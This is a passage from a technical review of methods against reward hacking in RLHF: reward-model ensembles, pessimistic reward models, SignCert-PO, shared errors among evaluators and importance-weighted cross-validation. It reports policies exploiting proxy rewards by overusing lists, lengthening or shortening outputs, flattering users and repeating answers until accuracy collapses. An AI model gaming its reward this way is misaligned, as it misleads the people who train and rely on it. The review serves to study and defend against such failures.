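Barla and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of prompts and responses, the amount of data their cautious method requires depends on how well the data cover the good policy used for comparison, whereas for methods without this caution it can depend on how well the data cover every policy. They also report consistent improvements over ordinary direct training for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. However, each policy learns from only a fraction of the comparisons. The 2023 experiment gave every candidate all the data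 because training on less had led to higher validation loss.

A single reward model can also represent uncertainty. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) compute the score from non-negative factors, each with its own probability distribution, and push most of the factors towards zero. With a 2-billion-parameter base model and 40,000 training comparisons, their model's held-out accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. Their main reinforcement learning comparison did not include the ensemble, so it doesn't show whether their model or the ensemble would better withstand optimisation.

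### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Another approach is to find the responses a reward model overrates and train it to score them lower. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) use a three-step method for this in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*.

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the preference data.
2. Draw 64 responses to each prompt and find the one with the highest score. Adjust the reward model to reduce the gap between that score and the score of a reference response, while keeping its loss on the preference data low. Repeat this with the adjusted model.
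3. Train a policy on the result.

The preference data stop the second step from lowering scores indiscriminately. Lowering the score of a kind of response that people clearly prefer increases the loss, while lowering a high score that no comparison supports adds little to it.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of the policy's summaries that a larger language model preferred to human-written ones.

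| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 40.8 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model collapsed. The policy trained with the pessimistic one did not, even though it moved a KL distance of 114 from the starting model. On this task, pessimistic training replaced the KL penalty, but the best results with the two reward models were almost the same. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty reached 98.3% positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary reward model with a penalty.

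Xu and colleagues also prove that best-of-n with the pessimistic reward model does nearly as well as best-of-n with any other reward model, as long as the data cover the responses the other model would choose. The proof assumes that some reward model in the class being searched matches the true reward exactly, whereas Hansen and Racine's theorem about averaging assumes that every candidate is misspecified.

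### Checking the direction of each update

Many current training algorithms sample a group of responses to a prompt and calculate each response's advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error in the sign pushes the policy the wrong way.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how easily each sign could flip. The last layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of features. Let w be those weights, h the features of a response and h̄ the group's average features. The advantage is then A = w·(h − h̄). Changing w by a vector of length ε changes A by at most ε‖h − h̄‖, so the smallest change that can flip the sign has length

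Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. A response with an advantage of 2 at a distance of 4 from the average has Δ = 2/4 = 0.5. If ε is 0.1, the response keeps 80% of its advantage. If ε is 0.6, the factor is −0.2 and the update slightly reduces the response's probability. The method sets ε for each batch so that a chosen share of its responses, such as 40%, have their updates reversed.

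This method needs one reward model and almost no extra computation. Ono and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning and with an ensemble of three smaller reward models that used an uncertainty penalty. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's response to the reference response.

| Task and policy | Starting model | Ordinary training | Ensemble with penalty | SignCert-PO |
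|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO beat ordinary training in five of the six settings, although the lead was small in one of them. In the first row, where the gain was largest, ordinary training peaked at 55.8% before collapsing to 21.0%, so a developer who stopped at the peak would have got most of the benefit. A simpler version of SignCert-PO that ignored the features and discounted responses with scores close to the group's mean reached 54.3%.

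SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. Its gold reward also collapsed when the KL coefficient was 0.001. As in the 2023 experiment, the team tuned the methods using the gold model's scores.

In the ensemble results, the uncertainty penalty did worse than ordinary training in all four summary settings, and in the first row it left the policy worse than the starting model. Using three reward models of 1 billion parameters instead of 410 million didn't help, and the win rate was 5.9%. One of that policy's summaries mostly repeated the word "help", which suggests that all three reward models may have overrated the same kind of text. The penalty did help on the instruction-following task, but the 2023 experiment used the same benchmark, so its early success may not carry over to other tasks.

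### What caution costs

Caution can reject good but unusual responses. If the fifth candidate in the first example is the only one that recognises a correct but unfamiliar proof, A is the best response and both cautious rules reject it. Experiments can show this problem only indirectly. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model lowered its win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, which Xu and colleagues see as a sign of the problem. In one of Ono and colleagues' tests, the reward model was trained on 20 rounds of preference data and had overfitted. Every setting of SignCert-PO then did worse than ordinary training, with win rates of 43% to 56% compared with 64%.

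Another problem with the minimum is that it follows the worst candidate. Suppose five candidates have independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1. The mean's error then has a variance of 0.20, and the minimum's has a variance of 0.45. The minimum is also too low by 1.16 on average, but this shifts all responses equally and doesn't affect their ranking. So when errors are symmetrical and the candidates are equally good, the minimum is a noisier score than the mean. It is worth using only if large overestimates are the main danger.

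The problem is worse when candidates differ in accuracy. If one of five candidates has errors with three times the standard deviation of the others', its score is the minimum for about 37% of responses, often by a wide margin. Fitted weights would give such a candidate little influence.

These ensemble rules detect errors only through disagreement among the candidates, so they miss any mistake that all the candidates make. Where the candidates disagree only by chance, the penalty for disagreement adds noise to the score. In Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness runs, the plain mean did slightly better than the mean minus the standard deviation.

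### Adding cross-validation weights

The two approaches are compatible. Cross-validation estimates how much each candidate contributes on ordinary comparisons, and a penalty responds to disagreement on a particular response. Hahami and colleagues' formula allows any distribution over the candidates, so a developer could replace the equal weights with fitted weights w_k:

cautious score = −c × log(w₁e^(−r₁/c) + … + w_K·e^(−r_K/c)).

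Each candidate k then caps the cautious score at r_k + c × log(1/w_k), which is its own score plus an allowance that grows as its weight shrinks. The allowance is 1.6c for a weight of 0.2 and 4.6c for a weight of 0.01, so a candidate that did badly on held-out data still limits the score, but less tightly.

Suppose cross-validation gives the fifth candidate in the first example a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. A's weighted mean is then 6.4, more than three times that of B or C, so weighting alone makes the possible mistake much worse. With c = 1, the cautious scores are 1.92 for A, 1.42 for B and 2.00 for C, so C wins.

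Using fitted weights for both the mean and the variance penalty can hide disagreement between candidate reward models. A fitted weight is not the probability that a candidate is right, and it is often zero for a candidate that adds little to the average. A candidate with zero weight has no effect on the penalty, and if one candidate gets all the weight, the penalty disappears. A developer could avoid this by using the fitted weights for the mean and equal weights for the variance, or by giving every candidate a minimum weight.

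The second difficulty is choosing c or λ. Held-out log loss is a poor guide, because the penalty is meant for responses that ordinary comparisons rarely contain. Choosing the value properly would require training policies with several values and collecting new judgements of their outputs.

No published test appears to combine cross-validation weights with a disagreement penalty, although the idea is simple enough that someone may have tried it. Hahami and colleagues weight ensemble members equally and report no experiments. A useful test would compare the fitted average and the plain mean, each with and without the penalty, at the same KL distance.

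## Do the candidates share the errors that optimisation exploits?

Averaging candidate reward models, fitting weights to them or penalising their disagreement can correct only errors on which the candidates differ. How much these methods help therefore depends on how strongly the candidates' errors are correlated and whether a policy can exploit the errors they share.

### How correlation limits an average

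Take J candidates on a common scale. Suppose each candidate's error has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and any two candidates' errors have correlation c. The variance of the mean error, v, is the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix divided by J². The matrix contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of cσ², so

v = σ²(1/J + c(J − 1)/J) = cσ² + (1 − c)σ²/J.

In the second form, cσ² is the variance of the shared error and (1 − c)σ²/J is the variance that remains from the individual errors. Adding candidates shrinks only the second term. The table gives v when σ² is 1.

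| Correlation c | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Survey statisticians express the same result as an effective number of independent candidates, which is J/(1 + (J − 1)c) for J candidates with correlation c. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.67 for five candidates and never exceeds two, however many are added.

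Two reward models can disagree often even when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. For example, if each is right on 70% of comparisons and they disagree on 20%, their errors have a correlation of 0.52.

### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate shared error from disagreement. They define disagreement as the average squared distance between the candidates' scores and their mean. Once each candidate's constant offset for the prompt has been removed, its expected value is

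disagreement = σ²(1 − c)(J − 1)/J.

Disagreement and v add up to σ². With five candidates and σ² = 1, disagreement is 0.8 and v is 0.2 when the errors are independent. When c is 0.5, disagreement falls to 0.4 and v rises to 0.6. For errors of a given size, more disagreement means a more reliable mean, because disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging removes.

They also prove that nobody can find the shared part of the error from the scores alone. Suppose all five candidates score answers with a list one point higher than similar answers without one. The answers with lists may really be one point better, or they may be no better and all five candidates may overrate them by one point. The scores are the same in both cases. More generally, take any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero. Adding h to true quality and subtracting it from every candidate's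 error leaves every score unchanged. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as human labels, or an assumption about the form of the errors.

### How much a search can exploit

Write K for the number of responses in best-of-n, since J is the number of candidates. Afrin and Shihab prove that the mean score of the selected response exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

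√(2v log K),

apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The proof bounds the largest of the K errors. For any positive λ, the expected maximum is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2, and choosing λ = √(2 log K / v) makes this as small as possible. The errors must average zero over the responses being searched, and large errors must be no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. The K errors need not be independent of one another.

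The table applies this to the best of 256 responses. Its last two columns come from a simpler case, in which true quality and the errors are normally distributed and unrelated, and true quality has variance 1.

| Candidates | v | Bound on overstatement | Average overstatement, normal case | Average true quality, normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Five, c = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.58 | 1.34 | 2.23 |
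| Unlimited, c = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.35 | 1.15 | 2.31 |
| Five, c = 0 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.52 | 2.58 |

Five correlated candidates provide most of the improvement that any number of them could, but less than half of what five independent candidates provide.

The loss in true quality compared with the best of the K responses is at most twice the bound. Both results also hold for a search that depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given the search history. Policy training can break this condition by moving towards responses that the candidates score too highly. True quality falls only if the errors grow as quality declines, and averaging prevents this only if those errors differ between candidates.

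### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested five open reward models from three families, using a sixth from another family as a stand-in for true quality. Four of the five, covering all three families, were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. Choosing the best of 32 responses by the mean of these four, rather than by a single model, reduced the overstatement of the chosen response's quality by 33% for one policy and 46% for another. The chosen response's shortfall from the best available one fell by only 10% and 16%. The comparisons covered only one choice of single model and one set of four, so the results may partly reflect which models were added.

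A second test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and tried every combination of the five models. Averaging the scores of all five led to a correct choice from 32 attempts 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

One of the other combining rules, which was close to JMA, chose weights that minimised the variance of the combined error on separate problems. It picked a correct answer 0.8 percentage points more often than the plain mean (interval −1.7 to 4.2). Using the single model that did best on separate problems was 2.5 points worse than the mean (−6.7 to 0.8). None of the five alternatives was clearly different from the plain mean, but the policy solved only 3% of the problems and the test used only 120 of them, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

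They also derived a guarantee that a developer can calculate from data without assuming that large errors are rare. It was valid but useless with 80 pairs of answers, because the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, while the estimated error variance was typically about 0.02. Reducing the allowance to that level would take about 100,000 pairs.

### Noisy labels look like shared errors

The figure of 1.5 effective models may be too low, because the stand-in for true quality also has errors. If it overrates a response by one point, every candidate's measured error on that response is one point too low. Such errors add the same amount to every entry of the covariance matrix, just as an error shared by the candidates would.

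Errors in human labels have the same effect. Suppose two reward models are each truly right on 90% of comparisons, their mistakes are independent, and 20% of the labels are wrong at random. The models then appear to be wrong together on 17% of comparisons, mostly because of bad labels, and their measured errors have a correlation of 0.53. A developer could conclude that the models share many errors, when both are actually wrong on only 1% of comparisons.

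Afrin and Shihab propose using two measures of quality whose errors are independent. The developer calculates one candidate's errors against the first measure and the other candidate's against the second, so the same noise no longer appears in both. In the example with wrong labels, using separate raters reduces the measured correlation to zero. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate was 1.63 with one noisy measure and 0.62 with two.

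Independent measures are hard to find outside tasks with checkable answers. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried as stand-ins for quality had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Raters can also share biases, so adding a second rater may not expose the first one's bias.

### Equal accuracy, different winners

Eisenstein and colleagues give the best evidence on where individual errors come from. Their 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged once a policy was optimised to score highly.

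In one test, the largest reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries. The average score was 0.67 before selection, and the models scored their own picks 2.88 on average. When models from the same pretraining run but with different fine-tuning seeds scored those picks, the average was 2.63, so 89% of the apparent gain remained. With models from other pretraining runs, the average was 2.35, and 76% of the gain remained.

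The unconfirmed part is error specific to individual models, which averaging can reduce. The confirmed 76% is an upper limit on the real improvement, because it may include errors that all 25 models share.

As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

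Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. Out of 64 summaries, the one with the highest plain mean score from five models beat the starting policy's summary 90.0% of the time when the models had different pretraining seeds, and 87.3% of the time when they had different fine-tuning seeds. The figure for a single model was 85.3%.

The gap was much larger in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The table shows the gold reward on the helpfulness task with 220-million-parameter models.

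| KL coefficient | Single model | Mean, fine-tuning seeds differ | Mean, pretraining seeds differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.050 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the gold reward in every column, so none of the averages prevented over-optimisation. But the reward fell by about 0.5 when the pretraining seeds differed, compared with about 1.4 or more in the other two columns.

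The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the candidates and may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when they used a separately trained language model as the judge.

Few developers can afford to pretrain five models, but many can fine-tune reward models from different public base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the choice of base affects a reward model's values as well as its accuracy. It reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, which reappeared when both bases were trained with the same source and amount of preference data. Candidates built on one base would therefore share its bias, and mixing bases would dilute it. However, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can train a worse policy when its base differs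 from the policy's.

### Failures common to every candidate

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that their policies picked up from every member of an ensemble. They found several, even with different pretraining seeds:

- On the helpfulness task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%.
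- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Raters had only slightly favoured longer summaries and copying.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which removes one way of being wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles give good estimates of uncertainty near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into regions where all the candidates extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Overall disagreement between the candidates' scores can increase during training even while they all score a few exploitable features in the same way.

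Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found a more severe failure with more varied evaluators. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on GSM8K without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the log probability of an evaluator replying "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers. When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed.

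They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the averaged reward continued to rise. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded. In the run with a single evaluator, such patterns included repeating the final answer many times and calling it the only logical conclusion.

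The evaluators were general language models answering a question, so reward models trained on preferences might fail differently. One of the four was the policy itself, so they were less independent than they look. But averaging log probabilities is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average log probability corresponds to only 31%. The policy therefore had to fool most or all of the evaluators.

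Including a few known answers helped more than adding evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, and it declined only slightly when they included it in 1%.

Current reward models share some biases but not others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the leader on RewardBench 2 at the time. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. All five were also prone to sycophancy. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it on between 24% and 63% of the questions they had otherwise judged correctly.

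Length bias, however, differed in direction between models. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised length so heavily that they often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Averaging an older model with a newer one could partly cancel this bias, but would leave the other two in place.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases by editing each reward model's internal features. For hedging, they found a direction that separated hedged answers from direct ones and subtracted it. This greatly reduced the penalty on hedging in every model, with little change in benchmark accuracy. The same method failed for sycophancy because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

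*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model's bias towards one feature may shift optimisation pressure to other features correlated with it, and names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements for length. If averaging has the same effect, cancelling the length bias could lead the policy to exploit the two biases that all five models share.

### Evidence from other language models

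Studies of general language models suggest that choosing candidates from different companies only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

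Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were more accurate. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. A developer who shortlists candidates by benchmark score may therefore be selecting for shared errors.

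*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that mistakes overlap more among more accurate models. The study covered 130 models, grouped them by accuracy, and compared models from different developers within each group. Its measure of overlap adjusts for accuracy because two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors were independent.

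They also found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. A judge used as the measure of true quality may therefore miss errors it shares with the candidates.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors in a panel of nine language models from seven families. On 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44, which made the nine judges equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. A majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracies would have reached 99.5%. The best single judge reached 95.5%, but identifying it required the correct answers.

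Weighting the judges by cross-validated accuracy left the panel at 92.7%. Using the correlations between their errors instead closed 21% of the gap between that figure and 99.5%, but did worse than a majority vote on another task. Mixing judges from different model families helped little. In Kohli's main test, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, the three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different families.

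### What cross-validation can and cannot correct

Cross-validation uses held-out human labels to reveal the comparisons that every candidate gets wrong, which the scores alone can't show. A developer can read these comparisons to find out what they have in common. But if the weights add up to one, an error that is identical in every candidate stays at its full size in the combined score. Weights with a different positive sum would scale true quality and the shared error equally, so the error would distort the ranking just as much.

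When candidates share an error to different degrees, changing their weights can reduce it. If five candidates give undeserved bonuses of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 for lists, equal weights give a bonus of 0.7. Fitted weights could lower this to 0.3, but no further, by putting all the weight on the last candidate. Errors of opposite sign can cancel completely. If one candidate has a length bias of +0.6 and another has a bias of −0.2, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 reduce the combined bias to zero.

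A developer who has identified a shared error can also correct it directly. For lists, the developer adds a term to the weighted score that equals 1 when a response contains a list and 0 otherwise, and fits its coefficient, which can be negative, to held-out labels. This works only if the developer thinks to look for lists and has enough data.

The amount of data needed can be large, because a very small bonus can change a policy. Eisenstein and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05 in the run where lists became common. In the ideal solution, a bonus of b multiplies the odds of a list by e^(b/0.05). If the starting policy used lists in 8% of its answers, a bonus of 0.12 would raise the share to about half.

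The same bonus changes the predicted preference between two otherwise equal answers from 50% to 53%. Only comparisons in which exactly one response contains a list are informative, and these would make up about 15% of the total. If raters were indifferent to lists, a developer would need roughly 7,500 held-out comparisons to detect the error at two standard errors, and would probably miss it with 1,000.

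### Measuring the shared part for a given set

To find out whether a particular set of candidates shares exploitable errors, a developer can repeat Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison with human judgements added.

1. Put the candidates on a common scale by fitting each one to held-out preferences.
2. Train a policy on one candidate alone, or use best-of-n, with as much optimisation as the final policy will undergo.
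3. On a few hundred new prompts, measure the average gain in score over the starting policy, first by the candidate used for training and then by the others.
4. Ask people to compare the two policies' responses, and convert the win rate to the same scale. A win rate of 73% corresponds to a gain of roughly 1.
5. Repeat this with each of the other candidates as the one used for training.

Suppose the gain is 2.2 when measured by the candidate used for training, 1.7 by the other candidates and 1.0 by human judgement. Averaging can reduce the error of 0.5 that is specific to the training candidate, but not the error of 0.7 that the other candidates share. With 400 human comparisons, the standard error of the human gain is about 0.1, so a shared error of 0.7 would be easy to detect.

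The raters should follow the same instructions as the people who labelled the original data, because less careful ratings would pull the win rate towards 50% and look like shared error. If most of the error is shared, adding candidates of the same kind will help little, and the developer would do better to spend the money on new labels for the optimised responses or on candidates with different training data and base models.

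## Do held-out comparisons represent the outputs that training produces?

Cross-validation estimates error on responses like those people have already labelled. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the proxy reward rates highly, and some of these are rare in the labelled data. The weights chosen by cross-validation can therefore be wrong for the responses that the trained policy produces.

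### Two risks, two sets of weights

Write r_w for the average of the candidates with weights w, and g for true quality. The weights have two different risks:

- labelled risk = average of (r_w − g)² over the labelled responses
- policy risk = average of (r_w − g)² over the responses of the policy trained on r_w

JMA minimises an estimate of the labelled risk, and its theorem assumes that new data resemble the sample. The weights w affect the policy risk through both the score and the responses that training produces. If one candidate were exactly right, giving it all the weight would minimise both risks. When every candidate is misspecified, the best weights for the two risks generally differ, however many labels the developer collects.

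Suppose 1% of the labelled responses are flattering. Candidate A has a squared error of 0.5 on ordinary responses and 9 on flattering ones, for an average of 0.585. Candidate B has a squared error of 0.8 on both kinds, and their errors are uncorrelated. Cross-validation selects A, and the best averaging weight on A is 0.8/(0.585 + 0.8) = 0.58. Now suppose training makes half of all outputs flattering.

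| Score | Error with 1% flattering | Error with 50% flattering |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.59 | 4.75 |
| Cross-validation weights (0.58 on A) | 0.34 | 1.73 |
| Equal weights | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| B alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weights refitted to the new outputs (0.14 on A) | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The equal-weight average is safer than A, the cross-validation winner. It is less than 0.01 worse than A on the labelled data and about 0.34 better after training. But after training it is still worse than B, the candidate that selection passed over. A falls behind B once the flattering share exceeds 3.5%, and the average falls behind B at about 17%.

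Such a shift doesn't require extreme optimisation. If flattering responses always get the highest scores, best-of-69 sampling makes half the outputs flattering, because 69 draws have an even chance of including at least one flattering response.

### Low error does not guarantee low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is the gap in true quality between the trained policy and the best available one.

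For example, suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1 and one kind of worthless response makes up 0.1% of the labelled data. A reward model scores this kind slightly above 1 and everything else correctly. Its average error is about 0.001, and only about two in 1,000 held-out comparisons contain such a response. But the policy that maximises the model's score produces only these responses, so its regret is as large as possible.

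When the average error is low, good coverage of the possible responses also limits the error on each one. If every possible response made up at least a share p of the labelled data and the average error were ε, the error on any one response would be at most ε/p. For long texts, p is so small that this limit is useless.

The construction is a worst case. The closest evidence on how often real reward models behave this way comes from studies that compare held-out accuracy with results after training.

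### How well benchmark scores predict training results

In Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 test, where results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores, all the responses came from the unmodified starting policy, so the reward models scored fairly ordinary text. Reinforcement learning changes the policy during training, and in that setting the benchmark scores were much less predictive.

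The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Training with well-matched reward models raised the average to about 60, whether their benchmark scores were middling or good. A model trained directly on the same preference data reached about the same level. Results fell sharply when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning, or when its base model did not match the policy's. Malik and colleagues found that scores on other benchmarks were also only weakly linked to training results. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-ranked reward model rather than simply download the model.

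The design may understate the effect of over-optimisation, because the reported results come from each policy's best intermediate checkpoint. If a policy peaked early and then collapsed, the results would not show the collapse.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a case in which better reward models did produce better policies. When the same policy was trained with each of four reward models, its average score over four chat benchmarks was 31.6 and 34.4 with the two older models, and 38.2 and 40.9 with the two newer ones. The reward model that led to the 40.9 also ranked first in Malik and colleagues' comparison, with a score of 84.1. But the models that led to the 34.4 and the 38.2 scored almost the same there, 75.3 and 75.5, so a developer comparing their benchmark accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either.

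*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports lower correlations. Its own ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. For two other personalised benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. These values suggest that the ranking covered only about six reward models, so even the highest correlation could easily be due to chance.

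None of these studies measured the reward models' errors on the optimised outputs. A change in the outputs would explain why benchmarks predict the results of reinforcement learning less well than those of best-of-n, but so would limits on what the policy can learn.

### Correcting a reward model without new labels

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) treat over-optimisation as a result of this shift. Their method reuses the original comparisons in three steps.

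1. Train a reward model as usual, then train the policy on 100,000 samples.
2. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, but multiply the loss on each by how much more likely the current policy is than the starting model to produce that pair of responses.
3. Continue training the policy on the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from the current policy. Repeat the last two steps if necessary.

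The multiplier in the second step is an importance weight. For responses y₁ and y₂, with π₀ the starting model and π the current policy, it is

π(y₁)π(y₂) / (π₀(y₁)π₀(y₂)).

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. The corrected runs used three stages.

| Task and policy | Starting model | Standard training | Corrected |
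|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The method won in all six settings, although only the first row averages several seeds. In another test, GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

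It is less clear that the importance weights caused the gains. In a single-seed ablation on the summarisation task, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, which achieves about two thirds of the full method's improvement over standard training.

Ackermann and colleagues also raised each weight to the power 0.001 to keep the weights stable, which made them nearly equal. A response pair that had become a million times more likely then counted only 1.4% more than one whose probability hadn't changed. Powers up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. The rest of the gain may therefore come from retraining the reward model, whatever the weights, because retraining replaces one set of chance errors with another. A control run that retrained it with equal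 weights would test this.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

The same correction can be used when choosing averaging weights. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by the ratio of the new data's density to the old data's density at that point. Averaging the reweighted losses over the old data gives the average loss over the new data, because the old density cancels. This works for any loss, model and training method.

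In one of their simulations, they fitted straight lines to a curve, with 150 training points centred on 1 and test points centred on 2. They used cross-validation to choose how strongly to reweight the training data. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the importance-weighted version. Choosing the best reweighting strength in each repetition would have given 0.069.

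The method has two main requirements, and preference data can meet both:

- **The same judgements.** The relation between inputs and outcomes must not change. This holds if raters judge a given pair of responses the same way whichever model wrote them.
- **Known, finite ratios.** A developer can calculate the ratios from the two language models' probabilities, but has to know which model wrote each labelled response. Many public datasets mix responses from several models.

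For JMA, the developer multiplies every product of held-out errors by the ratio before averaging the products into the matrix S. In the flattery example, flattering responses get a ratio of 0.50/0.01 = 50 and ordinary ones about 0.5. With enough data, this gives the correct best weight on A, 0.14.

Weighting greatly reduces the effective amount of data. Among 1,000 labelled responses, about ten are flattering, and they carry half the total weight. By a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the average squared ratio, so the 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 40 unweighted ones. A comparison's ratio is the product of its two responses' ratios, so 1,000 comparisons are equivalent to fewer than two.

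Small samples also tend to mislead in one direction. With 100 labelled responses, there is a 37% chance that none is flattering, in which case the reweighted estimate still favours A. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) studies this skew and how it affects model choice. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) adds a correction term that reduces the variance and leads to better choices. Neither approach can provide information about responses missing from the sample.

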